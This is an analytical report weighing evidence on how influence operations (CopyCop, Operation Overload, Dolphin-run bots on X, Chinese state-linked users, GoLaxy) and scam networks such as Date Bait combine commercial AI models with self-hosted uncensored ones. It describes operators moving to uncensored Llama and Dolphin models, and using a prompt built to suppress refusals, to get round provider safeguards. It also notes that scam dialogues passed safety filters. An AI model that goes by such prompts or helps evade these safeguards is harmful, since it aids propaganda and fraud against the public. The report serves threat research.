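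Black Forest Labs, which makes Flux, told WIRED that its safeguards include metadata that lets platforms recognise AI images. Atanasova said that the images she and her colleagues reviewed contained no metadata. It could be missing because the operators ran their own copy of Flux with this feature switched off, because uploading or screenshotting the images removed it, or because the images came from a different generator.

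Nobody has established which version of Flux the campaign used, if it used Flux at all. The detection tool's current documentation, Sightengine's *AI-Generated Image Detection*, lists a single score for Flux.1 Dev, Flux.1 Schnell and Flux Pro. People can download the first two, while Black Forest Labs offers Pro only as a service. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025), a study of stereotypes, used the original downloadable Flux-1 weights and an older model to generate more than 16,000 images. Because the score covers all three variants, it can't show whether the Overload model was open-weight. Atanasova's remark about tools open to everyone fits the use of a public website at least as well as the use of a private copy.

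The evidence for a hand-off is even weaker. The campaign also cloned voices. In a video from February 2025, a French academic appears to urge Germans to riot and vote for the far-right party AfD, but the voice is fake and was laid over footage from her university's YouTube channel. Using an image generator and a voice cloner in the same campaign would be side-by-side use rather than a hand-off. The researchers judged that the text of the campaign's emails was not AI-generated, and there is no published evidence that a chatbot wrote the image prompts or the scripts.

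In May 2026, Google reported again on Operation Overload, having found videos that joined genuine footage of journalists to montages with a fabricated voiceover. It suspected voice cloning because the voiceover closely matched the journalist's real voice. Google based the finding on its monitoring of the open internet and named no tool. The finding supports the earlier observation that the campaign clones voices, but adds no evidence about Flux or where any model ran.

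The same report describes influence operators who asked Google's AI for help with articles, other media and code. Google had not found the resulting material in circulation, whereas for Overload it had the published material but not the requests.

Overload reached more people than Stop News, at least on TikTok, where 13 accounts got 3 million views before the platform demoted them. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, a review of AI-enabled influence operations that includes Overload, found that AI let the operations produce more content faster, but the quality stayed low.

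### Posts and videos from unknown sources

Material that a provider doesn't recognise as its own does not always come from a second model. In October 2025, OpenAI described a probably Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write posts accusing the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, of taking drugs. The posts came with a video that OpenAI's models had not made and that the Philippine government had already denounced as a deepfake or otherwise altered. The operators may have reused an existing video, and there is no sign that ChatGPT's output went into making it.

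OpenAI's June 2026 report describes no campaign that passed work from one model to another. In one of the two campaigns it covers, which blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, the operators used ChatGPT to write comments, create comic strips and add text to existing pictures. They needed a second model less than the Stop News operators, who wanted video.

The other campaign, which attacked American tariffs and technology policy, was linked to X accounts that falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI found that none of those accounts appeared to have posted text from its models, although they reposted and interacted with accounts that had. Another model or a person using a template might have written the claims about the leak.

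In Stop News, the Claude operation and Overload, outsiders know about the additional model only from its output or from a prompt meant for it. No company has published logs from the model that received the work, and if that model was self-hosted, no company has any. Pictures, voices and video are easy to distinguish from a chatbot's text, so investigators can tell that another tool was probably involved, but a second text model is much harder to notice. When A2Z's accounts returned in August 2024, OpenAI needed its own records to tell that their AI-written posts had not come from its models.

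## Influence networks that replaced commercial models with self-hosted ones

Outsiders can sometimes notice a change of text model without a provider's records, because careless operators publish their model's mistakes along with their propaganda. Researchers noticed such a change in a network of political bots on X and in CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites. They concluded that both networks' operators had started with OpenAI's models and later moved to uncensored open-weight ones. There is good evidence of self-hosting for CopyCop, but not for the bots.

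### The bot network on X

*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024), a Clemson University paper, identified at least 686 accounts that had made more than 130,000 posts between January and September 2024. The accounts posed as American conservatives and only replied to other users. They supported Donald Trump, attacked four Democratic Senate candidates and backed a losing candidate in each of two Republican primaries. They also chatted about sport, probably to look like real people.

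On 7 May 2024, one account told Senator Sherrod Brown that it was an AI language model trained by OpenAI. Later posts often included the name Dolphin, which belongs to a family of uncensored models made by the developer Eric Hartford. Some posts also mentioned saving kittens and earning a $2,000 tip. These remarks echo a system prompt (standing instructions a model receives before the user's request) that Hartford had published to make Dolphin as compliant as possible.

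Linvill and Warren used these slips to date the switch to June 2024. But a slip only shows that a model was in use that day, not when the operators adopted it. One of the Dolphin slips is in an undated post against a World Health Organization pandemic treaty, a subject the researchers otherwise date to May. It could have been a late post on the subject, or the network could already have been using Dolphin in May, the month of the OpenAI slip. In that case, it would have used both models for a while.

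The number of posts rose sharply in mid-June, which is consistent with the network having switched to a new, cheaper model. However, Trump and Joe Biden debated later that month, and a network built for the election would probably have become busier anyway.

The leaked instructions are so peculiar that they are better evidence for Dolphin than a slip that reveals only a model's name. But the name and the kittens are not independent clues, because Hartford's prompt starts by telling the model that it is Dolphin. Another model with the same prompt might also use the name. The simplest explanation is still that someone who copied Dolphin's prompt was running Dolphin.

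The evidence that the network first used an OpenAI model is weaker. Linvill and Warren quote a single post, and other companies' models sometimes name OpenAI as their maker. So the operators may have used an open-weight model from the start and later switched to another. The researchers hedge their claim, writing that the network "seems to have been first created using OpenAI".

They were more definite about the motive, writing that the operators chose Dolphin to avoid the industry's usual ethical limits. The borrowed prompt supports this, since its purpose is to suppress refusals. But most of the posts they quote are partisan opinions or remarks about hockey and baseball, which a commercial model might well have written. The operators could also have switched because OpenAI had closed their account, or to save money on days with more than 1,000 replies, and the posts would look the same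 whatever the reason.

Public posts also can't show where Dolphin ran, so self-hosting is plausible but not established. The operators are unknown. Linvill and Warren thought a lone enthusiast was highly unlikely, given the number of accounts and the technical skill involved. The targets, which included a North Carolina voter ID law, did not look like ones a foreign government would choose. They considered a domestic campaign possible, if not likely.

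The network had little visible effect. By mid-September, its posts had received 3,131 likes, about one for every 40 posts, and 2,453 reposts. The accounts had an average of 24 followers, most of them apparently fake. But a typical reply got several dozen views, which would add up to several million across the network.

### CopyCop's early use of OpenAI's models

Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), published on 9 May, described twelve websites in the CopyCop network, most of them posing as American, British or French news outlets. By March the sites had published more than 19,000 articles, not counting those on DCWeekly, the oldest site. The operators took articles from real outlets such as Fox News, Al Jazeera and La Croix, and used a language model to translate or rewrite them with a political slant. New articles appeared about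 once an hour, so the process was probably at least partly automated.

More than 90 articles on one site included the operators' instruction to the model to attack the French government's policies from a conservative position. The instruction doesn't name the model, but Recorded Future considered it "very likely" that the operators used OpenAI's. It cited phrases such as "an AI language model" and "many additional markers" that it did not list, so the evidence is indirect and readers can't check most of it.

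Recorded Future linked the sites to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who had fled to Moscow and reportedly owned DCWeekly. Its follow-up, *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024), reported that after the exposure, the operators registered nearly all of 120 new websites within three days. They moved most of their hosting from Russia to the United States and dropped the traffic-counting tool that had helped investigators find the first sites. They also invented more than 1,000 journalists.

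The new articles contained fewer obvious traces of AI. More than 250 had headlines with "Special Report" and a two-digit number, which Recorded Future took to be a leftover from a language model. Recorded Future did not identify the model's developer this time.

### The server and the GRU's money

In October 2024, The Washington Post reported on more than 150 documents that a European intelligence service had obtained. According to the article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, Dougan's sites began having trouble reaching Western AI systems that spring. Dougan then pressed Valery Korovin, head of a Moscow institute called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, for a powerful server that would generate its own AI content. An officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, provided funding, and the server started up that summer.

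Dougan denied running the sites or receiving any money and called the documents fabrications. Korovin dismissed most of the claims as absurd. If the documents are genuine, they are strong evidence, because they record private requests and payments rather than public boasts about technology.

The American government gave a similar account on 31 December 2024, when it sanctioned Korovin and the institute. *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere* states that the institute built a server for generative AI tools with financial support from the GRU, which also helped maintain at least 100 websites and contributed to the rent of the apartment that housed the server. A machine in an apartment could easily run a small language model.

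The notice almost certainly concerns the same operation, because the institute, its director, the GRU's role and the approximate number of websites all match. It doesn't mention Dougan, CopyCop or any particular model, however. According to the Treasury, the institute wanted to avoid foreign web-hosting companies that would block its activity, whereas the Post's documents also mention trouble with AI systems. One server could have solved both problems, and the Post reported that the server also let Dougan restart a blocked domain.

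The two accounts may not be independent, since American officials could have seen the same intelligence as the newspaper. The Treasury did not publish its evidence, but the decision to impose sanctions suggests that officials found it credible.

CopyCop filled its new websites with AI-written articles in May and early June, apparently before the server was ready, so the dates don't suggest an abrupt switch away from commercial models. Either the trouble with Western systems was only partial, or the operators had found another model in the meantime.

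### The evidence for Llama

Based on four clues, Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) named uncensored versions of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 as candidates for the model on the server. Llama 3 is an open-weight model that Meta released in April 2024.

| Clue | What it supports | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| An article from February 2025 gave the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends, as January 2023 | A model of roughly Llama 3's age | Recorded Future gives Llama's cutoff as March 2023, and models often misstate their own |
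| At a Moscow roundtable in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama | The Llama family | An actor's statement, partly about future plans |
| In March 2025, a website tied to Dougan had a login page for Open WebUI, a chat interface | Self-hosting | Open WebUI can also connect to commercial models |
| A script that Dougan showed on French television had a function for restarting Ollama, a program that runs downloaded models | Self-hosting | Dougan chose what to show, and the function doesn't name a model |

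The script is the best of these clues. Its function for restarting Ollama is useful only to someone who controls the machine Ollama runs on, so it is direct evidence that the network used self-hosting software, though not that it ran Llama. The script also fits the documents about the server, which came from a separate source.

Recorded Future then chose two specific versions, dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b and Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored, because they were the most popular uncensored ones on Hugging Face and in Ollama's library. Popularity is a reasonable basis for a first guess, but it is weak evidence of which model a particular server runs. The first version belongs to the same Dolphin family as the model in the Clemson study, but this doesn't suggest a link between the two networks, since anyone can download these models.

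Recorded Future wrote in its key findings that CopyCop was likely using both versions. In the detailed analysis, it concluded only that one of them was "potentially" in use, which is closer to what the clues support. It also called the base model Llama 3 in some places and Llama 3.1 in others. Dougan had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to further train Western models. If that training took place, CopyCop's model would no longer match any version on Hugging Face.

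### More websites, but little attention for most of them

Recorded Future counted more than 300 new CopyCop websites in 2025 by September, compared with twelve in its first report. The network had added Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili to its languages. McKenzie Sadeghi, a researcher at NewsGuard, told the Post that the new server had led to an explosion of output and more sites. Self-hosting may well have contributed, but it can't explain all the growth, because the operators had registered 120 sites in May 2024, before the server started.

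Few people seem to have noticed the AI-written articles. In June 2024, Recorded Future found little or no sharing of them on social media, except for those on one new French site. A year later, only six of 35 new websites aimed at Americans had carried the network's own fabricated stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 only republished rewritten news.

The fabricated stories did much better. People appear to have written most of them, often with a forged document, a fake witness or a deepfake video as proof. One video falsely accused Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, of abusing a student, and received nearly 5 million views on X in a day. Researchers thought Dougan's network was probably behind it. NewsGuard estimated that all the network's posts, articles and videos together received 64 million views between September 2023 and October 2024, up from 37.7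 million by May 2024.

That increase coincided with the new server, but also with the last months of an American election campaign. The server's text model probably contributed mostly by filling websites with ordinary news so that fabricated stories there would look more credible. None of the published view counts measure how much this helped.

Recorded Future uses CopyCop and Storm-1516 as names for the same network, but a report by the SGDSN, the French government's defence and security secretariat, lists Storm-1516's operations and CopyCop's domain names in separate annexes. The two names can make the network's AI-written articles seem more successful than they were, because the largest audience figures are usually for its stories rather than for the websites, which the evidence about text models covers. For example, Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT*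 (2025) cites NewsGuard's finding that five Storm-1516 claims from November 2025 had 43 million views.

### Activity in 2026

Storm-1516 remained active throughout 2026. In February, a fake French website claimed that the US Department of Justice had released emails involving Jeffrey Epstein, according to NewsGuard, which has tracked a series of false claims about President Emmanuel Macron. In April, Bloomberg published a long investigation of the operation. Meduza's summary of it, *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), gives the example of a forged BBC report about a stolen Cézanne in Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky's office.

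Bloomberg identified more than 190 fabricated stories between August 2023 and March 2026, with hundreds of millions of views in total. Over 40% aimed to weaken support for Ukraine, and a third concerned foreign elections. iPress reports these figures in *Storm-1516 перетворила російську дезінформацію на конвеєр*, a Ukrainian account of the investigation, and adds that Microsoft has renamed Storm-1516 Neva Flood and classifies it as a Russian state actor.

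DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes how accounts linked to Storm-1516 spread four falsehoods about the Baltic states in the summer, partly through copies of real news websites. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) reports that by early November the operation was making false claims about three Democratic candidates for the US Senate.

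Copied logos and staged videos reveal very little about which text model the operators use. The clues that point to Llama all date from the first half of 2025. By late 2026, the operators could have downloaded a much better model without changing anything that outsiders would notice.

### Did the new models really replace the old ones?

CopyCop probably replaced commercial models for most of its website articles. The server, the script and Dougan's remarks all support this, and Recorded Future judged self-hosting "very likely". The network also used AI for branding and for fake voices and faces, including audio that imitated Barack Obama in August 2024, but the researchers did not name the tools. The Treasury mentioned "generative AI tools" on the server, which could include image or voice models, but did not list the tools. The operators could have kept using commercial services for these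 jobs, or for translation and programming.

The evidence from published mistakes is also biased and may exaggerate the uncensored model's share of the work. Recorded Future points out that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and CopyCop's articles contained complaints generated by a model that had failed to produce text in the required format. A commercial model that followed its instructions exactly would have left no such mistakes.

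This bias matters more for the network on X, where the evidence for a switch comes from such mistakes. The posts are evidence that the operators had begun using Dolphin by about June 2024, but not that they had stopped using OpenAI's models. Linvill and Warren had only the public posts, but OpenAI could check its records to see whether the accounts that generated the earlier replies had stopped being used.

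## Chinese state-linked operators who used ChatGPT beside locally run models

In two Chinese cases, the evidence of other models comes from ChatGPT's logs, because users pasted in code and internal reports that mentioned them, whereas the bots on X and the CopyCop websites revealed their models through public mistakes. In both Chinese cases, ChatGPT helped with programming and office work, while downloaded models apparently did, or were at least meant to do, some of the monitoring and propaganda.

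### Peer Review

In its February 2025 report, OpenAI named a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that promoted and reviewed surveillance software "Peer Review". The operators were probably in China. They wrote in Chinese during mainland office hours. Their requests varied enough to suggest that people typed them by hand.

The operators had ChatGPT write what read like sales pitches for the software, which was called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to the pitches, it collected posts from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit and picked out discussions of Chinese politics, especially calls to attend human rights demonstrations. The operators also had ChatGPT proofread claims that the results had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. OpenAI could not verify any of this.

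Another account in the cluster asked ChatGPT to debug and modify code that seemed to be for the same tool. The model this code specified most often for analysing posts and writing text was llama3.1:8b, the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, run through Ollama, a program that also appeared in Dougan's script.

The code is a direct trace of Llama and much better evidence than the sales pitches, which were meant to impress clients. People usually debug a program because it failed when they ran it, so someone had probably at least tried Llama on a developer's machine. But OpenAI could not see whether, how or where anyone had deployed the code, and a failed test does not show that a service reporting to embassies was ever in operation.

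The same user also mentioned Qwen and an unspecified DeepSeek model while working on code for analysing malware. This is weaker evidence because the mentions don't establish what either model was for. The user had ChatGPT write a performance review that claimed credit for phishing emails sent on behalf of Chinese clients, but OpenAI found no sign that AI had written the emails.

OpenAI saw no evidence that the surveillance tool ran on OpenAI models, but the operators asked ChatGPT to translate and analyse screenshots of English documents, including announcements of Uyghur rights protests in Western cities. The tool was supposed to do similar work automatically. Either it could not read images or it wasn't ready, and in the meantime people were doing some of the monitoring by hand in ChatGPT.

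In a separate case, Sponsored Discontent, OpenAI describes operators using ChatGPT to translate and expand Chinese articles for Latin American news sites. The case study shows no use of a second model. The report's summary can give the impression that there was one, because it covers these anti-American Spanish articles along with its remark about another American lab (evidently Meta).

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

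In February 2026, OpenAI described the account of a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit regular status reports on "cyber special operations", a term for covert campaigns against Chinese dissidents and foreign critics of the Communist Party.

In mid-October 2025, the user asked for something else. The Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became prime minister, had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, and the user wanted help with a plan to discredit her. It had six parts:

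- posting and amplifying negative comments about her
- attacking her position on immigration, partly through emails from invented foreign residents to Japanese politicians
- stirring up complaints about the cost of living
- accusing her of far-right leanings
- directing anger at American tariffs, to draw attention away from China
- spreading positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered the first five parts but not Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operation had also asked Japanese influencers for support and launched several hashtags, one of which means "right-wing symbiont".

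The hashtag's wording is odd enough to search for, and OpenAI found small numbers of posts using it on X, the art-sharing site Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, alongside memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and American tariffs. In November, the same memes appeared with a more natural Japanese version of the hashtag. One YouTube channel used both versions on copies of the same video, so the operators had probably corrected their Japanese.

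Hardly anyone saw the posts. None of the YouTube videos had more than four views by 28 November, posts on X typically had no engagement, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. There may have been more posts at first, since the user reported that the platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

The timing is good evidence that the user had inside knowledge. The user described the plan privately in mid-October, and the matching posts appeared later, some from accounts created on 27 October. Someone who had only read about the campaign could not have described the plan in advance.

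It is much less clear what replaced ChatGPT, or whether the user needed a replacement. The user already had a six-part plan when ChatGPT refused, and the campaign followed most of it. A person or a local model could have filled in the details, and the public posts would look the same either way. The refusal kept ChatGPT out of the planning, but there is no evidence that it caused the user to switch to another model.

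The posts do contain one sign of another model. A Pixiv account that used the hashtag had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and they did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. They can't have come from the three local models that the user named in another report either, because none of those makes pictures. The campaign therefore probably used an unidentified image generator, possibly a commercial one.

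### The local models and other claims

According to one of the user's monthly reports, the province's teams had tried two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and YOLOv8, which finds and labels objects in images. The name DeepSeek-R1 alone doesn't identify which size of model they tried, because DeepSeek released much smaller versions alongside the full model.

OpenAI could not confirm the claim. Across all the reports, the user described AI being used for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and internal paperwork, which OpenAI called a "systematic use of AI". But the claim about the three models is only that teams had experimented with them, which could mean anything from a brief trial to daily use.

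OpenAI was able to check some of the user's other claims against public material.

| User's claim | What OpenAI found | What it could not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| The Takaichi campaign launched a particular hashtag | The hashtag, on accounts mostly created in late October | Whether any Japanese influencers helped |
| Operators built a website exposing personal details of more than 20 dissidents | A site whose logo used the name the user gave | Its effect on the dissidents |
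| Operators spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian | A Voice of America report on such a campaign, and an X account that posted an obituary in August 2023 | Who ran the account |
| Operators filed thousands of false complaints about the dissident Hui Bo on X | X had restricted Hui's account, and impostors appeared in searches for it | Whether anyone sent the complaints |
| 300 operators worked in the user's province | No public evidence | The number |
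| Teams experimented with three local models | No public evidence | Whether any of them ran |

The website and the fake obituaries are the weaker matches because the user could have learned about both from the news. OpenAI had exposed the website in May 2024 and linked it to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network of fake accounts, and Voice of America had reported the obituaries in 2023. The hashtag is better evidence because the user had discussed the campaign before it became public.

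One X account also links the Takaichi campaign to the user's claims about dissidents. The account posted the hashtag five times on 19 November. Its only earlier activity was in January, when it replied nine times to a post by the dissident known as Teacher Li about a study by the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. The replies insulted Li and the group, and the user had described attacks on both.

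The user also described events that left no trace online. They wrote that operators had posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident, and that others had forged documents from a US county court to get an account taken down. These claims, like the one about local models, may well be true, but the matched hashtag does little to support them.

### GoLaxy's leaked files

Leaked Chinese files from GoLaxy, a technology company in Beijing, offer another view of this kind of work. In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to the 399 pages. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Goldstein pasted parts of them into a language model to find out what they were. Goldstein's colleague Brett Benson, who reads Chinese, was "very skeptical" at first but came to consider them important. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) announced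 their release on 8 September.

According to Defense One (2025), GoLaxy grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, but there is no public confirmation that the government directly controls it. According to a New York Times report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the company's public business is analysing public sentiment, but it privately claimed that it could reshape opinion for the government. Its system for doing so is called GoPro, short for Smart Propaganda System. The files include profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress.

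Press reports have linked the system to DeepSeek with increasing certainty. Goldstein told Iain Thomson of The Register that some of the documents refer to the company using DeepSeek. SC Media, summarising that interview, reported that GoLaxy "employs systems like DeepSeek". The Record then described DeepSeek as the model behind the company's fake personas.

The files support this less well. Most pages are images, and the searchable text in GoLaxy's files does not include the name of any large language model. Much of the text is also too old to refer to DeepSeek, which did not exist until 2023. In a pitch from about 2020, the GoPro team promised software that could continue a text, rewrite a draft in several versions with the same meaning and produce long articles, so GoPro must originally have used something else. Even a detailed specification for an intelligence-monitoring system, dated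 6 March 2024, covers speech recognition and video search without any reference to a named language model.

Better evidence that GoLaxy later adopted DeepSeek comes from outside the leak. *中科天玑携Deepseek发布全要素AI舆情系统*, a promotional article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, announced a GoLaxy monitoring product that used DeepSeek and Shenji, a model from the computer maker Sugon. The product was for domestic government work, such as warning officials about a rise in noise complaints. Even in an advertisement, a company has little reason to name a supplier's model that it doesn't use. The article is weaker evidence that GoLaxy used DeepSeek for the fake personas, since a company can use a model in one product and not in another.

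None of these accounts establishes whether GoLaxy ran DeepSeek on its own machines or used a hosted version, and none reports that the company used ChatGPT or another closed Western model. GoLaxy therefore helps show how Chinese contractors talk about AI, but it is not a case of combining open-weight and commercial models.

### Documents compared with logs

The 2020 pitch shows why such documents need care. The team claimed to have several hundred humanlike bot accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram, and the speaker told visiting officials that parts of GoPro were already in use at a military intelligence bureau, the Ministry of State Security and the government's Hong Kong and Macao office. But in an internal plan for 2021, GoLaxy's staff listed identifying the system's core users as a task for 2022 and 2023. Those agencies may have tried a few components, but a team with several committed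 government customers would be unlikely to need two years to identify its users.

Researchers disagree about how far the company got. Goldstein and Benson wrote in an essay reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that GoLaxy was "already undertaking such operations". *Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg's (2026) study of China's opinion-management industry for the German Marshall Fund, cites research that found that the accounts in the files were at an early stage and not yet part of sophisticated campaigns. The study also concludes that fully autonomous systems still seem to be mostly in testing. GoLaxy denied everything to The New York Times, but pages about its government relationships disappeared from its website after the newspaper contacted the company. The deletions make the files look more authentic, but they aren't evidence that the sales claims in the files are accurate.

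Some of the files are finished work. In a weekly report on Taiwan covering 25 November to 1 December 2023, analysts counted 634,448 posts and interactions about the coming election and advised mobilising an "online army" against the ruling party's messages. This is strong evidence that GoLaxy monitored the election and recommended interference, but not that anyone followed the recommendation.

A provider such as OpenAI can see from its logs when a user typed something and from which account, and it can compare a request in mid-October with another two weeks later. Leaked files may have missing dates, unknown authors or uncertain origins, but they can include staffing plans, sales targets and several years of work by many people, which few users would paste into a chatbot.

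The status reports on cyber special operations were internal documents, like GoLaxy's pitch, but OpenAI got them from a log. The log is excellent evidence that the user submitted the text on a certain date, but what the text says about DeepSeek is no more reliable than it would be in a leaked memo. The Llama code from Peer Review also came from a log, and it is better evidence of a second model because it contains instructions for running one.

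### How far one user can speak for an institution

The hashtag and the low engagement figures in one update are good reason to believe that the user behind the status reports worked on real operations and had access to real reports. The user wrote that their unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of these posts (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. An official who was inventing figures to please a superior would probably have chosen better ones.

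But a user who edits reports may know much more about social media activity than about servers, and may have learned about the models from a line another team supplied. That team would have had a reason to mention them, because, as Ohlberg describes, China's government is pressing officials to adopt AI under a programme called "AI+". A unit that had tried DeepSeek once could easily have put it in the monthly report.

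The figure of 300 operators covers one province. The user mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere, but OpenAI concluded only that the national total was at least in the hundreds. Multiplying 300 by the number of provinces would assume that they all had teams of the same size, and assuming that they all used the same models would be even riskier. Ohlberg found that Chinese agencies buy opinion-monitoring services from many competing companies, often local ones, so neighbouring provinces may have quite different software.

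The user may also be unusual in using ChatGPT at all, since colleagues who worked entirely with local models would not appear in OpenAI's logs. If the province's teams really had DeepSeek and Qwen, either model could have polished a status report. The user might have had no access to them or might have preferred ChatGPT. In either case, the institution ran local models and one employee used ChatGPT on the side, which would be a personal habit rather than a strategy of combining the two.

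To support the user's claim, OpenAI cited its earlier reports on Peer Review and on the phishing accounts that had asked about DeepSeek. Those cases make it more likely that people working for the Chinese state have tried open-weight models, which are free to download and avoid the restrictions on American services, but they don't show that this province did. OpenAI has no output from a local model in any of the three cases, and only Peer Review includes code that would run one.

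## Scam networks and chatbots sold to criminals

A single chatbot can do a lot of what scammers need, because much of their work is conversation, often in languages they don't speak. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria that ran old schemes and mostly used ChatGPT to translate, write messages and produce social media posts. One Cambodian network invited people into WhatsApp groups where half a dozen supposed investors chatted about trading. The scammers had translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block, so the different voices were not evidence that they used several models.

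### Date Bait

In February 2026, OpenAI described a more elaborate scam, which it named Date Bait. The scam targeted young Indonesian men and very probably operated from Cambodia. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer.

The scam began with paid social media ads, written with ChatGPT, for an invented dating and escort service called Klub Romantis. The ads were aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. They linked to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist, offered a menu of women and relationships, and then sent the target to Telegram, a messaging app. There, staff using ChatGPT and automation built on the API continued the conversation as the receptionist. They steered the target to a fake dating platform with a feed of AI-generated announcements congratulating imaginary customers on their prizes.

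A staff member called a "mentor" then took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the target to complete a series of "missions", each requiring a larger payment than the last. Finally, the scammers invented a fee to extract one more large sum, which they called the "kill", and blocked the victim.

Scammers also used ChatGPT for office work, such as translating between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff and writing daily reports with an estimated "kill" value for each target. One user gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

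Date Bait's staff typed into ChatGPT, and its software sent requests to OpenAI's API. OpenAI called this mix of manual and automated work unusual, but it isn't evidence that Date Bait combined models from different suppliers. An outsider who saw only the chatbot and the Telegram messages might have suspected two suppliers, but OpenAI could see both kinds of use in its own records.

OpenAI thought the network was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month. Its main evidence was what the scammers typed, which suggested that they had hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure. It also thought the targeted ads played a large part in attracting people, so even an accurate total wouldn't measure the AI's contribution.

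OpenAI's other recent scam cases look similar. False Witness, in the same report, used at least six fake law firms to target people who had already lost money to fraud, and one of its websites imitated the FBI's complaint centre. Some of the lawyers' profile pictures were apparently stolen or AI-generated, but OpenAI didn't name any tool that might have made them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) covers a network around the Cambodian city of Poipet that ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time. The operators used ChatGPT for text and for images such as forged passports and legal notices, so they had little need for a second model.

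### Accounts from inside the compounds

Former scam workers can describe tools that never appear in an AI provider's logs. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Most had been low-level workers, many of them trafficking survivors. The researchers started asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed after that reported using ChatGPT daily.

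The insiders also described strict instructions to avoid Chinese models because the syndicates feared government surveillance. That fear makes sense for DeepSeek's own service but not for a downloaded model, so the managers were probably thinking of hosted services or didn't know the difference.

At least three-quarters of the 34 interviewees described synthetic media such as face-swapping in short video calls, which scammers use to make a persona seem real. ChatGPT doesn't provide live face-swapping, so many compounds must have used it alongside another AI tool. Gressel and colleagues don't name the face-swapping software, which could be a commercial product or something the compounds ran themselves.

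These statements come from the actors themselves, mostly people who copied text into ChatGPT and pasted the replies into chats. Some syndicates had their own software teams, which built translation systems and deepfake tools. A low-level worker might have used one of those systems without knowing which model it used.

Romance scammers may also have less need for uncensored models than malware writers do, because most of their messages look like ordinary friendly conversation. Gressel and colleagues gave romance-scam dialogues to three widely used safety filters, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, and the filters flagged none of them.

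### Services that offered scammers several models

Some scammers use several models because a supplier has already combined them. Frank on Fraud's *Super-AI Scammers ChatGPT* (2025), a June slide deck, describes a Telegram bot with more than 81,000 members. Members used a public channel to ask for translations, compliments for a target, a picture showing the scammer in hospital, or one person's face on another's body. The bot claimed to use Claude and ChatGPT.

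Anthropic followed up this lead and reported on the bot in August 2025. It found that the bot used Claude, which it advertised as a "high EQ model", to write emotionally intelligent replies, and used other models to generate images. According to Anthropic, the bot had over 10,000 monthly users. Most of the messages and linked channels were in Chinese, and the targets included people in the United States, Japan and Korea.

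The bot is a real case of one service using several models, but the evidence is stronger for some models than for others. Anthropic is well placed to recognise its own model. The only evidence that the service used ChatGPT is the bot's own claim. Anthropic did not name the image models, which could have been closed or open-weight.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a much larger operation. A Chinese app studio had built more than 20 dating apps and advertised the profiles on them as real people. About three-quarters of the profiles were personas run on Claude. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 of these personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. Users bought coins in the app to pay for further conversation.

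| Job | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Conversation for the AI personas | Claude |
| Suggested replies for the paid workers to tap | A small model that was not Anthropic's |
| Scoring faces for attractiveness, checking photos and voices | The same small model, apparently |
| Profile pictures | An image-editing model |
| Live video calls and following users on social media | Paid workers |

This is clearly side-by-side use, and the evidence for it is stronger than in any of the other scams. Anthropic had the conversations in its logs. It probably knew what the other models did because the studio had also used Claude to build the apps. Anthropic passed details to the other models' providers and worked with other AI labs to disrupt the operation. That suggests the other models ran on company servers, since a lab could do very little about a downloaded copy. They could still have included open-weight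 models hosted by a company.

The apps were also more automated than any scam the compound insiders had described. Gressel and colleagues heard of no scam in which models handled all of the trust-building, and insiders told them that trafficked labour was still cheaper than API access. The studio had automated most of its conversations, though it sold messages rather than leading victims towards a fake investment.

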